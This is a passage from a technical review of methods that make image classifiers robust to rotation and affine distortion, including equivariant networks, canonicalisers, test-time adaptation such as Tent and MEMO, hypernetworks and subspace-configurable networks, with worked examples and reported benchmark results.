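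The comparison also lacks moment normalisation, which works best on images like affNIST's, where whole digits appear on black backgrounds. According to the dataset's page, much of the difficulty comes from the large shifts, and centring the ink would remove those with almost no computation. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the gain requires a learned energy.

### Networks with affine equivariance built in

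The alternative to canonicalisation is to build the symmetry into the classifier. A network equivariant to quarter-turns applies each filter in four orientations, but one equivariant to all affine transformations would need infinitely many versions of each filter. *Enabling Equivariance for Arbitrary Lie Groups* (MacDonald, Ramasinghe and Lucey, 2021) uses a random sample of them.

The first layer of MacDonald and colleagues' network compares the image with a filter warped by different affine maps, and gives one response for each map. Enlarging a filter increases its area and therefore its response, so the layer multiplies by a determinant to compensate. They prove that without this factor the layer is equivariant only to maps that preserve area. The next layer combines the responses at neighbouring maps, which it samples at random close to the identity.

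The last layer takes the largest response, but responses can grow without limit over the affine group, so the layer has to search within a bounded set of maps. A large distortion may move the maximum outside that set, so the invariance theorem covers only distortions small enough to keep it inside. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also assumes an ideal network with exact integrals.

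The network trained only on ordinary MNIST digits and scored 95.08% on affNIST, compared with 66% for a conventional convolutional network in earlier work. In single runs, cutting the samples in the second layer from 100 to 25 lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 88.0%, and using one sample lowered it to 30.0%. Sampling also limits the network's size, because computation grows exponentially with depth if every layer draws fresh samples. Three such layers with 100 samples each would need a million evaluations.

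Mironenco and Forré sample more efficiently by drawing the two factors of the polar decomposition separately, and ten samples were enough. Their network for translations and all linear maps with positive determinant scored 97.4% on affNIST, while a version restricted to translations and area-preserving linear maps scored 98.5%. They attribute the difference to the small amount of scaling in affNIST, which suggests that invariance to a larger group can lower accuracy when the data contain little of the extra variation.

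Kim and colleagues point out that TIED beats MacDonald and colleagues' network, but TIED's best score is below both of these. The equivariant networks were also trained without transformed digits, while the energy behind TIED's 96.95% was trained with them. Capsule networks, which represent the poses of an object's parts but come with few guarantees, had reached 98.1% in earlier work on the same task. TIED's advantage is that it works with an existing classifier, whereas MacDonald and colleagues' network takes 36 hours to train, according to Kim and colleagues.

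### A canonicaliser for linear maps

An equivariant network can also serve as the canonicaliser, with an ordinary classifier doing the recognition, as in the direct approach of Kaba and colleagues. In *Affine Steerable Equivariant Layer for Canonicalization of Neural Networks*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built such a canonicaliser for linear maps with positive determinant. It corrects rotation, scaling and shear, but not shifts or reflections.

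Their layers avoid sampling by using derivatives of the image. If a picture becomes twice as large, its brightness changes half as steeply from point to point. More generally, a linear map $A$ multiplies the brightness gradient by $A^{-\mathsf T}$, the inverse of its transpose. Li and colleagues combine first and second derivatives into further quantities that change by the same rule, and feed them through small trainable networks. The last layer outputs a 2×2 matrix $M(p)$ at every point $p$. When $A$ transforms the image, each matrix moves with its point and becomes $A^{-\mathsf T} M(p)$.

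The program must pick one matrix for the whole picture, from the same spot on the object every time. Li and colleagues choose the matrix with the largest absolute determinant, which they call Det-Pooling. Suppose the matrices at a dog's eye and tail have determinants of 3 and 2. Transforming the picture by a map $A$ with determinant 4 divides both by 4, to 0.75 and 0.5, so the eye's matrix is still chosen. The correction is the transpose of the chosen matrix. If the original picture has correction $C$, the transformed one has correction $CA^{-1}$, so both pictures end up in the same canonical form.

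As with rotations, equivariance alone doesn't make the canonical form upright. Li and colleagues therefore applied random linear maps to training images and trained the canonicaliser to output the inverse maps. The canonicaliser has fewer than 0.4 million parameters and processes each image in a single pass, whereas TIED uses thousands of energy evaluations.

The tests used digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, rotated by any angle, scaled by factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and sheared by up to 10 degrees. The classifier was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the original pictures with only slight distortions. The table compares it with a version trained on the full range of test distortions.

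| Method | Digits, original (%) | Digits, transformed (%) | Clothing, original (%) | Clothing, transformed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight distortions in training | 99.55 | 52.72 | 94.54 | 33.65 |
| Full distortions in training | 98.81 | 98.48 | 92.38 | 91.62 |
| Slight distortions, with canonicaliser | 99.19 | 98.68 | 93.29 | 91.40 |

The canonicaliser performs as well as training on the full range of distortions and loses less accuracy on the original pictures. Both methods used the test distortions in training, so the results don't show how well either handles larger ones. Erased labels seem to be a minor problem here, since the error on transformed digits is only 1.32% even though the test rotations include half-turns. People evidently don't write a 9 as an exact upside-down 6, and a network can use the differences to tell them apart.

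Li and colleagues also tested a classifier that was itself equivariant to affine maps. After training with slight distortions, it scored 63.29% on the transformed digits. They suggest that its many layers and repeated reductions in resolution weakened the equivariance it should have in theory. With the canonicaliser in front, it scored 99.08%.

### From digits to photographs

All these experiments use small pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds. Work on photographs has mostly dealt with fewer kinds of distortion, such as rotation and rescaling in Schmidt and colleagues' work on moths. The results on digits may not carry over to photographs, because the background distorts along with the object and a shear or shift leaves empty areas at the edges of the frame. These areas can mislead a canonicaliser during training, as the black corners of rotated pictures can.

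The energy would also have to come from a much larger model. For each digit, TIED evaluates the slope of its energy 12,800 times (64 runs of 50 steps with 4 perturbations each), which is feasible because the networks are tiny. The searches of Lindner and colleagues needed only 60 evaluations and may already be too slow for real-time use.

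## Changing the model's weights to suit the transformed input

There are two main ways to adapt a classifier's weights to transformed images. One is test-time adaptation, which updates the weights using a loss that needs no labels. The other is to learn before deployment how the weights should vary with the transformation, then compute the weights for each image's angle or scale.

### Turning the weights instead of the image

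Any correction that a canonicaliser makes to an image has an equivalent change of weights. Take a picture of four pixels, and a unit in the classifier's first layer with one weight for each pixel:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 20 \\ 30 & 40 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The unit multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results, which gives 10 + 40 + 90 + 160 = 300. Now turn the picture anticlockwise by 90 degrees:

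$$r \cdot x = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 40 \\ 10 & 30 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the same weights, the unit now outputs 250. A canonicaliser would turn the picture back and recover 300. Turning the weights anticlockwise to match the picture, so that their rows are (2, 4) and (1, 3), also gives 40 + 160 + 10 + 90 = 300.

In general, write the pixels as one long column $x$, the transformation as a matrix $g$, and the weights of all the first-layer units as a matrix $W$. Then

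$$W(g^{-1}x) = (Wg^{-1})x.$$

Correcting the image (left side) and correcting the weights (right side) give every later layer the same numbers, so the classifier's output is the same.

The equation holds for any correction that is linear in the pixel values, including a 45-degree rotation with bilinear interpolation. The corrected weights then include the same blurring and missing corners, so moving the correction into the weights doesn't avoid the damage.

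A fully connected first layer can take any weights, but other architectures restrict them. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position. Rotating only the first layer's filters produces rotated feature maps that no longer match the next layer's filters, so the filters in every layer have to rotate together. For quarter-turns, this reproduces the canonicalised output exactly, provided that the network treats all four sides of the image alike and averages over positions at the end. In a vision transformer, the patch-embedding weights have to rotate and the position embeddings have to be rearranged to match. A method that adjusts only a few of the weights may be unable to make such a coordinated change.

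### When an adaptation rule is invariant

Let $f_\theta$ be the classifier with weights $\theta$, and let $A(x)$ be the weights that an adaptation rule produces for the image $x$. The adapted system outputs $f_{A(x)}(x)$. It is invariant if

$$f_{A(g \cdot x)}(g \cdot x) = f_{A(x)}(x)$$

for every image and every transformation in the group. One way to satisfy this is to make the weights turn with the image. Write $g \cdot \theta$ for the weights whose effect is to undo $g$ first, so that $f_{g \cdot \theta}(z) = f_\theta(g^{-1} \cdot z)$ for every image $z$. If the rule is equivariant, meaning that $A(g \cdot x) = g \cdot A(x)$, then

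$$f_{A(g \cdot x)}(g \cdot x) = f_{g \cdot A(x)}(g \cdot x) = f_{A(x)}(g^{-1} g \cdot x) = f_{A(x)}(x).$$

Canonicalisation is the rule $A(x) = c(x) \cdot \theta$ with fixed base weights $\theta$, and it is equivariant because $c(g \cdot x) = g\,c(x)$. An equivariant rule is sufficient for invariant predictions but not necessary. For instance, if the base classifier is already invariant, its predictions stay invariant under a rule that never changes its weights.

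### Three methods of test-time adaptation

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method called test-time training. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to change how the classifier is trained. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) then adapted an ordinary pretrained classifier to one image at a time.

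| Method | Weights it updates | Loss | Images per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | The early layers, which two tasks share | Error on an auxiliary task, predicting how far the program turned the image | 1 (ten steps, or one step in the online version) |
| Tent | Scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, under 1% of all weights | Entropy of the predictions, averaged over the batch | 64 for ImageNet, 128 for smaller datasets |
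| MEMO | All of them | Entropy of the average prediction over distorted copies | 1 (one step) |

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For class probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

For two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, while 0.5 and 0.5 have the maximum entropy of 0.69. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often right, and predictions became less confident as the corruption got heavier.

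### Tent

Tent works inside normalisation layers, which many networks use to keep their internal values in a standard range. For each channel, such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

An ordinary classifier keeps the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its training images. Tent discards them and does the following for each batch of test images:

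1. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch itself.
2. It predicts the labels.
3. It computes the average entropy of the predictions, and the gradient of that average with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
4. It moves each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values take effect from the next batch.

Suppose fog halves the contrast of every picture, so that a channel's mean goes from 0 to 3 and its standard deviation from 2 to 1. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ puts the channel back in its usual range. After a quarter-turn, however, a channel that detects vertical edges responds to edges that were horizontal in the upright scene, though its mean and standard deviation may hardly change. Tent can strengthen some channels and weaken others, but no scale or shift can rotate a filter so that it responds to the edges that were originally vertical.

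In 2020 Tent lowered the error on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions, to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the means and standard deviations alone. But when Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a classifier trained on MNIST digits to photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Why lower entropy doesn't undo a rotation

Lowering the entropy of a prediction reinforces whatever the classifier already predicts. With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between their logits and $p$ the probability of one class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, so lowering the entropy always pushes $z$ further from zero. If the classifier gives a sideways dog a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", a gradient step of size 1 on $z$ raises the probability of "cat" to 0.74. The images in a batch share the adjustable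 weights, so the images that the classifier gets right can help correct its predictions for the others. But if rotation has made most of the predictions wrong, the shared update reinforces the errors.

Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* that geometric shifts can produce confident misclassifications, which SAR, one of Tent's successors, then strengthens as it adapts the model.

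Entropy minimisation would still fail the invariance condition if it could change every weight. Consider one gradient step from the base weights $\theta$:

$$A(x) = \theta - \eta\,\nabla H(\theta; x).$$

Rotating the image and the weights together leaves the prediction unchanged, so $H(g \cdot \theta;\, g \cdot x) = H(\theta; x)$. For quarter-turns, which only rearrange the weights, a step from $g \cdot \theta$ on the rotated image would therefore give $g \cdot A(x)$, as equivariance requires. But the rule isn't given $g$, so it starts from $\theta$, the weights for upright images, however the image is rotated.

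Running the minimisation to the end doesn't help either. Weights that make the classifier answer "dog" with certainty for every image give zero entropy, and so do weights that make it always answer "cat". An energy search chooses from a short list of versions of the input, whereas entropy minimisation over all the weights has a vast number of solutions with equally low entropy, most of them useless. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) measured a mild form of this problem. It ran DeYO, another successor of Tent, on images with severe zoom blur, adapting to one image at a time. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same entropy, 0.247 and 0.241, but with accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%.

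### A common angle and mixed angles

Tent applies one set of weights to the whole batch, which suits a camera that someone has mounted on its side. Suppose each image $x_i$ in the batch has undergone its own transformation $g_i$. To restore the first layer's usual outputs, the new weights $W'$ must satisfy

$$W' g_i = W \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If every $g_i$ is the same $g$, then $W' = Wg^{-1}$ is a solution. If some images have turned by 90 degrees and others by 180, then $W'$ must equal both $Wr^{-1}$ and $Wr^{-2}$. That is possible only if $Wr = W$, which means that a quarter-turn leaves each unit's weights unchanged. The unit with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 doesn't meet this condition. Replacing its weights with their average, 2.5 at every pixel, gives the same output of 250 for all four orientations, but the unit then measures only total brightness.

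A deep network can handle images at mixed angles by having separate detectors for each angle, as networks trained with rotated copies presumably do. A few gradient steps on the scale and shift parameters, using unlabelled images, are unlikely to create such detectors.

Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize across Domains on Single Test Samples*, tested Tent on rotated MNIST digits. They trained the base classifier on digits turned by 15, 30, 60 and 75 degrees and tested it on digits turned by 0, 45 and 90. When every digit in a batch had the same angle, Tent adapted well with large batches, such as 128 digits. With only a few digits, and especially with one, it helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. When the three test angles were mixed, Tent performed worse, and larger batches didn't fix this. This was a mild test, because every test angle was within 15 degrees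 of a training angle. The results therefore give little evidence of how Tent would work with a classifier that has seen only upright digits.

Even when all test inputs are rotated by the same angle, a method can't always identify the right correction. Danda and colleagues give an example with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. After a half-turn, the two crescents together cover the same region as before, but each class lies where the other one was. A method that compares only the overall distributions of the training and test data can't distinguish the right correction from one that is off by 180 degrees and swaps every label.

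Their own method has this problem because it matches distributions. It freezes the classifier and trains a second network to alter the test images until their features are distributed like those of the training images. To avoid the label-swapping solution, they start the second network as the identity, so it initially leaves the images unchanged. This makes sense for mild corruptions. In the crescent example, it should favour the correct solution if the test data have been rotated by 10 degrees, but the swapped one if they have been rotated by 170 degrees.

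### Test-time training when the input is rotated

Sun and colleagues built a network whose shared early layers split into two branches. One branch classifies the image. The other predicts whether the program has rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, an auxiliary task that needs no human labels. Both branches train together on ordinary labelled images. At test time, the program rotates the test image in the same way and updates the shared layers to reduce the rotation branch's error. The classification branch then labels the image using the updated layers. The standard version restores the original weights before the next image, while the online version keeps the changes.

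The method suited its original purpose of handling noise, blur and bad weather in upright pictures. If the input is already sideways, the auxiliary labels no longer match what the rotation branch learned.

| Turn by the program (the label) | Orientation of an upright dog after it | Orientation of a sideways dog after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 90° |
| 90° | 90° | 180° |
| 180° | 180° | 270° |
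| 270° | 270° | 0° |

The label always matches the orientation of the upright dog but is always a quarter-turn short for the sideways one. Suppose the branch gives a probability of 0.97 to the true orientation and 0.01 to each of the others. Its average loss is then 0.03 for the upright dog and 4.61 for the sideways one, so a better rotation branch leads to a larger loss on rotated inputs. If the dog is tilted by 45 degrees, each copy lies halfway between two orientations that the branch was trained to predict. If the branch divides its probability equally between them, the loss is 0.69.

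Reducing this large loss might improve the classification. To reduce it, the shared layers have to give the sideways dog the features that an upright dog used to have, or at least those the rotation branch uses. If the classification branch relies on the same features, it will then recognise the dog. However, the shared layers could change only the features that indicate orientation, which would leave the classification as it was or make it worse.

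Sun and colleagues prove a condition that separates the two outcomes in a simplified setting. Let $l_m$ be the classification loss and $l_s$ the auxiliary loss. If both gradients are bounded, $l_m$ is convex and smooth, and

$$\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then a small enough step on the auxiliary loss also lowers the classification loss. In other words, the two losses must call for similar changes to the weights. Neural networks aren't convex, but across 75 sets of corrupted images, the average of this product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy. Those sets contained no rotated pictures, so they don't establish whether the product is positive for a sideways dog.

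There is a more direct way to use the rotation branch. Let $p(k \mid x)$ be its probability that $x$ has turned by $k$ quarter-turns, counting modulo 4, and define

$$s_j(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \log p(k + j \mid r^k \cdot x).$$

The score $s_j(x)$ rates the hypothesis that the input $x$ arrived already rotated by $j$ quarter-turns. Rotating the input by one more quarter-turn shifts every score by one place, since $s_j(r \cdot x) = s_{j-1}(x)$. If there are no ties, choosing the $j$ with the highest score and undoing $j$ quarter-turns therefore canonicalises the input exactly, without updating any weights. Test-time training instead updates the weights to raise $s_0$, the score for an upright input, even when another score is much higher.

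The auxiliary task also gives no useful signal for some images. On video frames, online test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% for the same network without updates to 22.4%, but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues found that most of the aeroplane frames they inspected had black margins on two sides, so the network could work out the rotation from the margins alone. Without such margins, even a person often can't tell whether a picture of an aeroplane in the sky is the right way up.

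Later work changed the auxiliary task. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) uses a network that reconstructs hidden parts of the image. This task has no orientation label, so a rotated input doesn't conflict with it, but the task also doesn't require the network to interpret the image as if it were upright. *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023) learns the auxiliary loss during training so that it agrees better with the classification loss. Sun and colleagues' theorem requires this agreement.

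### MEMO

MEMO makes randomly distorted copies of a single test image and averages the classifier's predictions on them. It then takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average, and uses the updated classifier to label the original image. Each image's update starts from the original weights, so updates for images at different angles don't interfere with each other.

The entropy of the average prediction is different from the average of the entropies. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for one copy and 0.05 for another, with "cat" taking the rest. Each prediction has a low entropy of 0.20, but their average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69. The loss is therefore low only if the predictions are confident and agree. Zhang and colleagues reported gains of 1 to 8% over the unadapted classifiers on their benchmarks, which contained corrupted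 and unusual pictures but no rotation test.

MEMO comes closer than Tent to the invariance condition. If its copies are the four quarter-turns of the input instead of random distortions, all four versions of the dog produce the same set of copies, and therefore the same loss and updated weights (ignoring MEMO's small adjustment to the normalisation statistics). But the updated classifier is applied to the image as it arrived, and may still label a sideways dog differently from an upright one. In the earlier notation, $A(g \cdot x) = A(x)$, whereas the weights should transform with the image. Averaging the updated classifier's predictions over the same four copies would make the result exactly invariant, though the invariance would then come from the averaging.

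### Successors and recent results

Much of the later work tries to stop entropy minimisation from reinforcing the model's own mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two common remedies. EATA updates the weights only on images whose prediction entropy is below a threshold, and SAR looks for weights where the entropy stays low when the weights change slightly. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), entropy minimisation is still the dominant choice.

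Filtering by confidence doesn't reliably remove the errors. In an experiment on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that 28% of the test images were used for adaptation, but the classifier's predictions were correct for only 15%.

The original method, Tent, still does well on standard corruptions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared Tent, EATA and recomputed normalisation statistics on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption to small photographs. Tent had the largest average benefit, and its advantage was greatest on the noisiest images. None of the three methods collapsed over 256 batches without a reset. These results provide little evidence about rotation, because the 15 corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The closest to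 a geometric transformation is an elastic distortion, which bends the picture slightly.

Other work addresses the requirement for batches, such as *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), which bases its adaptation on the geometry of the classifier. Danda and colleagues point out that many of these methods are also limited because they assume batch normalisation, which computes its statistics across a batch, whereas vision transformers typically normalise each input separately.

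### Hypernetworks

The other approach is to learn, before deployment, which weights suit each transformation. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Potapov, Shcherbakov and colleagues (2018), in *HyperNets and their application to learning spatial transformations*, observe that a simple network can easily learn to turn pictures by 45 degrees, but needs different weights for any other angle. Their hypernetwork takes the sine and cosine of the desired angle and outputs a multiplier for each connection weight in the main network.

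The hypernetwork was trained to rotate MNIST digits by multiples of 45 degrees. A version with convolutional layers could also rotate digits by the angles in between, and rotate letters, which were not in its training data. For affine transformations, the hypernetwork received all six parameters. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 0.061 for an ordinary network that received the parameters as an extra input.

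In a further experiment, Potapov and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the rotated image instead of the angle, and trained the main network to output the upright digit. The resulting canonicaliser works by changing its own weights, and it turned even 6s and 9s upright.

Xiao and colleagues also generate weights from the image, but only those of the final layer, which turns features into class scores. During training, they repeatedly treat one of the known angles as new, so the network learns to adjust to an unfamiliar angle from a single digit. The adjustment takes one pass and no gradient steps. In their comparison with Tent, their method's accuracy was the same whether the test angles arrived separately or mixed.

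### Subspace-configurable networks

A full hypernetwork has to produce every weight of the classifier. Saukh, Wang and colleagues, in *Subspace-Configurable Networks*, a paper first titled *Representing Input Transformations by Low-Dimensional Parameter Subspaces*, reduce this to a few numbers. They store $D$ sets of weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_D$, called base models, and mix them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \beta_i(\alpha)\,\theta_i.$$

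Here $\alpha$ describes the transformation, for example by the cosine and sine of the rotation angle. A small configuration network with 64 hidden units converts $\alpha$ into the mixing proportions $\beta_i$, which add up to 1. If one base model suits upright pictures and another suits pictures turned by 120 degrees, each weight in the network for 60 degrees might be the average of the corresponding weights in those two models.

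Training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random angle and turns a whole batch of labelled images by it.
2. The configuration network computes the proportions for that angle, and the program mixes the base models.
3. The mixed network classifies the batch, and the classification error updates both the base models and the configuration network.
4. An extra penalty discourages the proportions from being similar at two random angles. Without it, the system could settle on one mixture for all angles, which would amount to ordinary data augmentation.

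Saukh and colleagues found that a few base models were enough, and that the proportions changed smoothly with the angle. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a continuous path of transformations has a corresponding continuous path of optimal weights. When they trained the system on shifted images using a classifier that was already invariant to shifts, the system correctly gave all but one of the base models a proportion of zero.

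Canonicalisation by quarter-turns is a special case of this design. This case has four base models whose first-layer weights are $W$, $Wr^{-1}$, $Wr^{-2}$ and $Wr^{-3}$ and whose other layers are identical, and the model that matches the angle gets a proportion of 1. By the first-layer equation, this system gives the same output as turning the picture back. Training a configurable network can produce other weights, and the network can also handle changes that have no inverse. For example, Saukh and colleagues trained one on flat projections of rotated three-dimensional objects, where part of the object is hidden.

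### Finding the transformation at test time

A configurable network needs to know the angle. If nothing supplies it, Saukh and colleagues search for the $\alpha$ that minimises the total entropy of the predictions on a batch:

$$\hat\alpha = \underset{\alpha}{\arg\min} \sum_i H\big(f_{\theta(\alpha)}(x_i)\big).$$

The search uses basin hopping, which alternates random jumps with local descents, and may run the classifier several hundred times per batch. Extra terms during training lower the entropy at the correct angle and raise it at a random one to make the minimum clearer.

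The search minimises entropy, the same loss as Tent, but it can only choose among the networks that training has prepared, so it can't end up answering "dog" for everything. The search can also satisfy the invariance condition. If rotating an image by $g$ and changing $\alpha$ to match always left the prediction the same, the rotation would only move each candidate's entropy to a new value of $\alpha$, as in an energy search, and the result would be invariant. With the four exact base models, the search is an energy search with entropy as the energy. A trained network meets the requirement only approximately, so its invariance is also approximate. The weights vary smoothly with $\alpha$, but the chosen $\alpha$ can jump when two angles have nearly equal entropy.

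With batches of four or more images, accuracy came close to that of the same network with a known angle. The published code rotates every image in a batch by the same random angle, so this result applies to batches with a shared rotation. A batch helps because the correct angle can be ambiguous from a single image. The network may confidently classify an upside-down 9 as a 6, but an upside-down 4 does not look like any digit, so the total entropy across both is still lowest at the correct angle.

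A motion sensor can replace the search for the rotation angle. Saukh and colleagues put a configurable network on a small camera board and used the board's motion sensor to read the angle when classifying traffic signs. The board needs to mix new weights only when its orientation changes. An ordinary network trained on rotated signs had to be four times as wide to match the accuracy of a configurable network with three base models, and took 7.6 times as long to classify each image. Knowing the angle also makes it possible to distinguish a 6 from an upside-down 9. A program could instead use the sensor's reading to rotate the image back, without changing the weights.

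## Canonicalisation and weight adaptation compared

No published experiment appears to compare canonicalisation with Tent or a similar method on the same rotated images. Canonicalisation papers transform clean images, while papers on test-time adaptation mostly use noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) comes closest. It compares Tent and several successors with DDA, which uses a diffusion model to alter the input instead of the weights, but its test images come from ImageNet-C and are not rotated. The comparisons on rotated images test canonicalisation against models retrained or fine-tuned before deployment.

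### When the transformation is known

Saukh and colleagues compared their configurable networks with a classifier trained on images after a program had undone their known transformations. The two networks had the same size and architecture, and the transformation was known in both cases, so the test isolates the difference between changing the image and changing the weights.

For rotations, configurable networks with a few base models came close to the accuracy of undoing the rotation, and sometimes exceeded it. Saukh and colleagues published these results only as plots. They also tested scaling by factors from 0.2 to 2, and the configurable networks were more accurate than undoing the scaling below 0.3 and above 1.2. Shrinking a 28-pixel picture to a fifth of its size leaves fewer than six pixels across, and enlarging it again doesn't restore the detail. Enlarging a picture loses the edges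 that move out of the frame. A network trained only on pictures at one fifth of their size also clearly beat the network that received re-enlarged ones. Saukh and colleagues suggest this is because different features matter at that size. Changing the weights therefore has its clearest advantage where the transformation destroys information.

The comparison also included a pooling network, which runs the same weights on many rotated copies of a picture and keeps the strongest response for each feature. On clothing pictures rotated by up to 180 degrees, it scored 88.03% with 13.3 million parameters. A configurable network with 16 base models scored 88.42% with 1.3 million parameters, and one with four base models scored 87.37% with under 0.4 million. However, the configurable networks received the angle as an input, and the pooling network did not.

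### Retraining against a search without training

When the transformation is unknown, retraining has been much more accurate than a training-free search. Lindner and colleagues compared the two on four datasets. They rotated the handwriting and sketch images by angles of up to 360 degrees, sheared them and rescaled them by factors of up to 1.8. For the three-dimensional shapes of ModelNet10, they used only rotation. Each table cell gives accuracy on the original test set, then on the transformed one.

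| Dataset | Classifier retrained on transformed copies (%) | Search with a trained energy (%) | Search without training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 98.7 | 98.6 / 98.1 | 95.1 / 89.8 |
| EMNIST | 83.2 / 82.1 | 76.7 / 75.6 | 64.4 / 56.1 |
| TU Berlin | 42.4 / 40.7 | 35.0 / 31.2 | 34.0 / 28.1 |
| ModelNet10 | 80.1 / 83.9 | 70.1 / 68.2 | 60.6 / 59.6 |

Equivariant networks did better still, with 83.9% on transformed EMNIST and 87.8% on transformed ModelNet10.

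The retrained classifiers and the trained energy (middle column) both had an advantage over the training-free search, because their training used the same kinds of transformation as the test. On transformed MNIST, training the energy closes 93% of the gap between the training-free search and retraining. It closes 75% on EMNIST, 35% on ModelNet10 and 25% on the sketches. A poor energy therefore accounts for most of the gap on handwriting, but not on sketches or shapes. Lindner and colleagues accept that retraining may be preferable if the transformations are known beforehand and retraining is feasible.

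The order was different on SI-Score, the benchmark of rotated objects pasted onto new backgrounds. A ViT scored 38.8% without correction and 46.2% after the better of two versions of a fine-tuning method by Hila Chefer and colleagues. The same kind of network, with its weights unchanged, scored 49.0% with Inverse Transformation Search and 49.5% with test-time augmentation. The fine-tuning taught the network to rely on the object instead of the background and wasn't designed for rotation, so this comparison is a weak test of what changing the weights can achieve.

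Trained canonicalisers do better against retraining than training-free ones do, at least for a few fixed angles. On quarter-turns, Panigrahi and Mondal's best canonicaliser beat fine-tuning on rotated copies by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but they also fine-tuned the classifier used with it.

Singhal and colleagues ran a small test of whether combining FoCal with rotation augmentation works better than either alone. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images rotated by multiples of 45 degrees. Its accuracy was 72% when trained with rotated copies, 72.1% with FoCal alone and 73.2% with both. A gain of about one point in a single experiment is only weak evidence that the two methods correct different errors, and Singhal and colleagues leave a rigorous study to future work.

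### Restricting the pretrained weights

Rahman and colleagues developed a method that makes pretrained weights less sensitive to rotation. It restricts the weights to patterns that a small rotation hardly changes, then fine-tunes the network within that restriction.

Take a unit that outputs $w^{\mathsf T}x$, where $x$ is the picture as a column of pixels. Turning the picture by a small angle $t$ changes it to about $x + tAx$, where the fixed matrix $A$ gives the rate at which each pixel changes. The output therefore changes by about $t\,w^{\mathsf T}Ax$. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, writes

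$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_i$, and each $\sigma_i \geq 0$ measures how strongly rotation affects the pattern $u_i$. If $w$ combines only patterns with $\sigma_i < b$, then

$$|w^{\mathsf T}Ax| \leq b\,\|w\|\,\|x\|.$$

A very small cut-off $b$ keeps only patterns that rotation doesn't change, such as total brightness, while a large $b$ leaves the weights unrestricted. Across all rotations, the relative change is at most $\pi b$ plus the error of the small-angle approximation. This bound applies to a single layer, so it doesn't guarantee that the network's predicted label stays the same.

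The table shows the results on ImageNet, first for upright photographs and then for random rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

| Network | Classifier alone (%) | With trained canonicaliser (%) | With restricted weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.67 / 77.29 | 76.51 / 75.81 | 82.28 / 80.56 |
| DINOv2 | 84.27 / 82.82 | 83.22 / 82.54 | 85.31 / 84.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.91 / 75.12 | 72.07 / 70.89 | 77.96 / 75.52 |

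The restricted weights are more accurate than the canonicaliser in every case, on both upright and rotated photographs, and need no extra network at test time. However, rotations of up to 30 degrees favour this approach, because the unmodified classifiers already handle them fairly well. As the range widens from 15 to 60 degrees, the restricted ViT's accuracy falls from 81.23% to 77.55% while the canonicaliser's stays at about 76%, so the gap shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.6. The canonicaliser would probably overtake it over the full 360 degrees, which Rahman and colleagues didn't test.

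On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, restricting the weights raised accuracy on rotated images by at most 1.3 points. The restricted ResNet-50 was also much less consistent than the ResNet-50 with the canonicaliser. On CIFAR-10, its invariance error was 0.2420, compared with 0.2729 for the original network and 0.1032 with the canonicaliser. The canonicaliser is therefore still the better choice for that network if consistent predictions matter more than correct ones.

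### The effect on ordinary images

Canonicalisation is worthwhile only if enough of the inputs need it. Suppose it lowers accuracy on upright images by $a$ points and raises it on rotated ones by $b$ points. It breaks even when the share of rotated images is

$$p = \frac{a}{a + b}.$$

The table applies this formula to the ImageNet results of Singhal and colleagues, who rotated photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy without FoCal, then with it.

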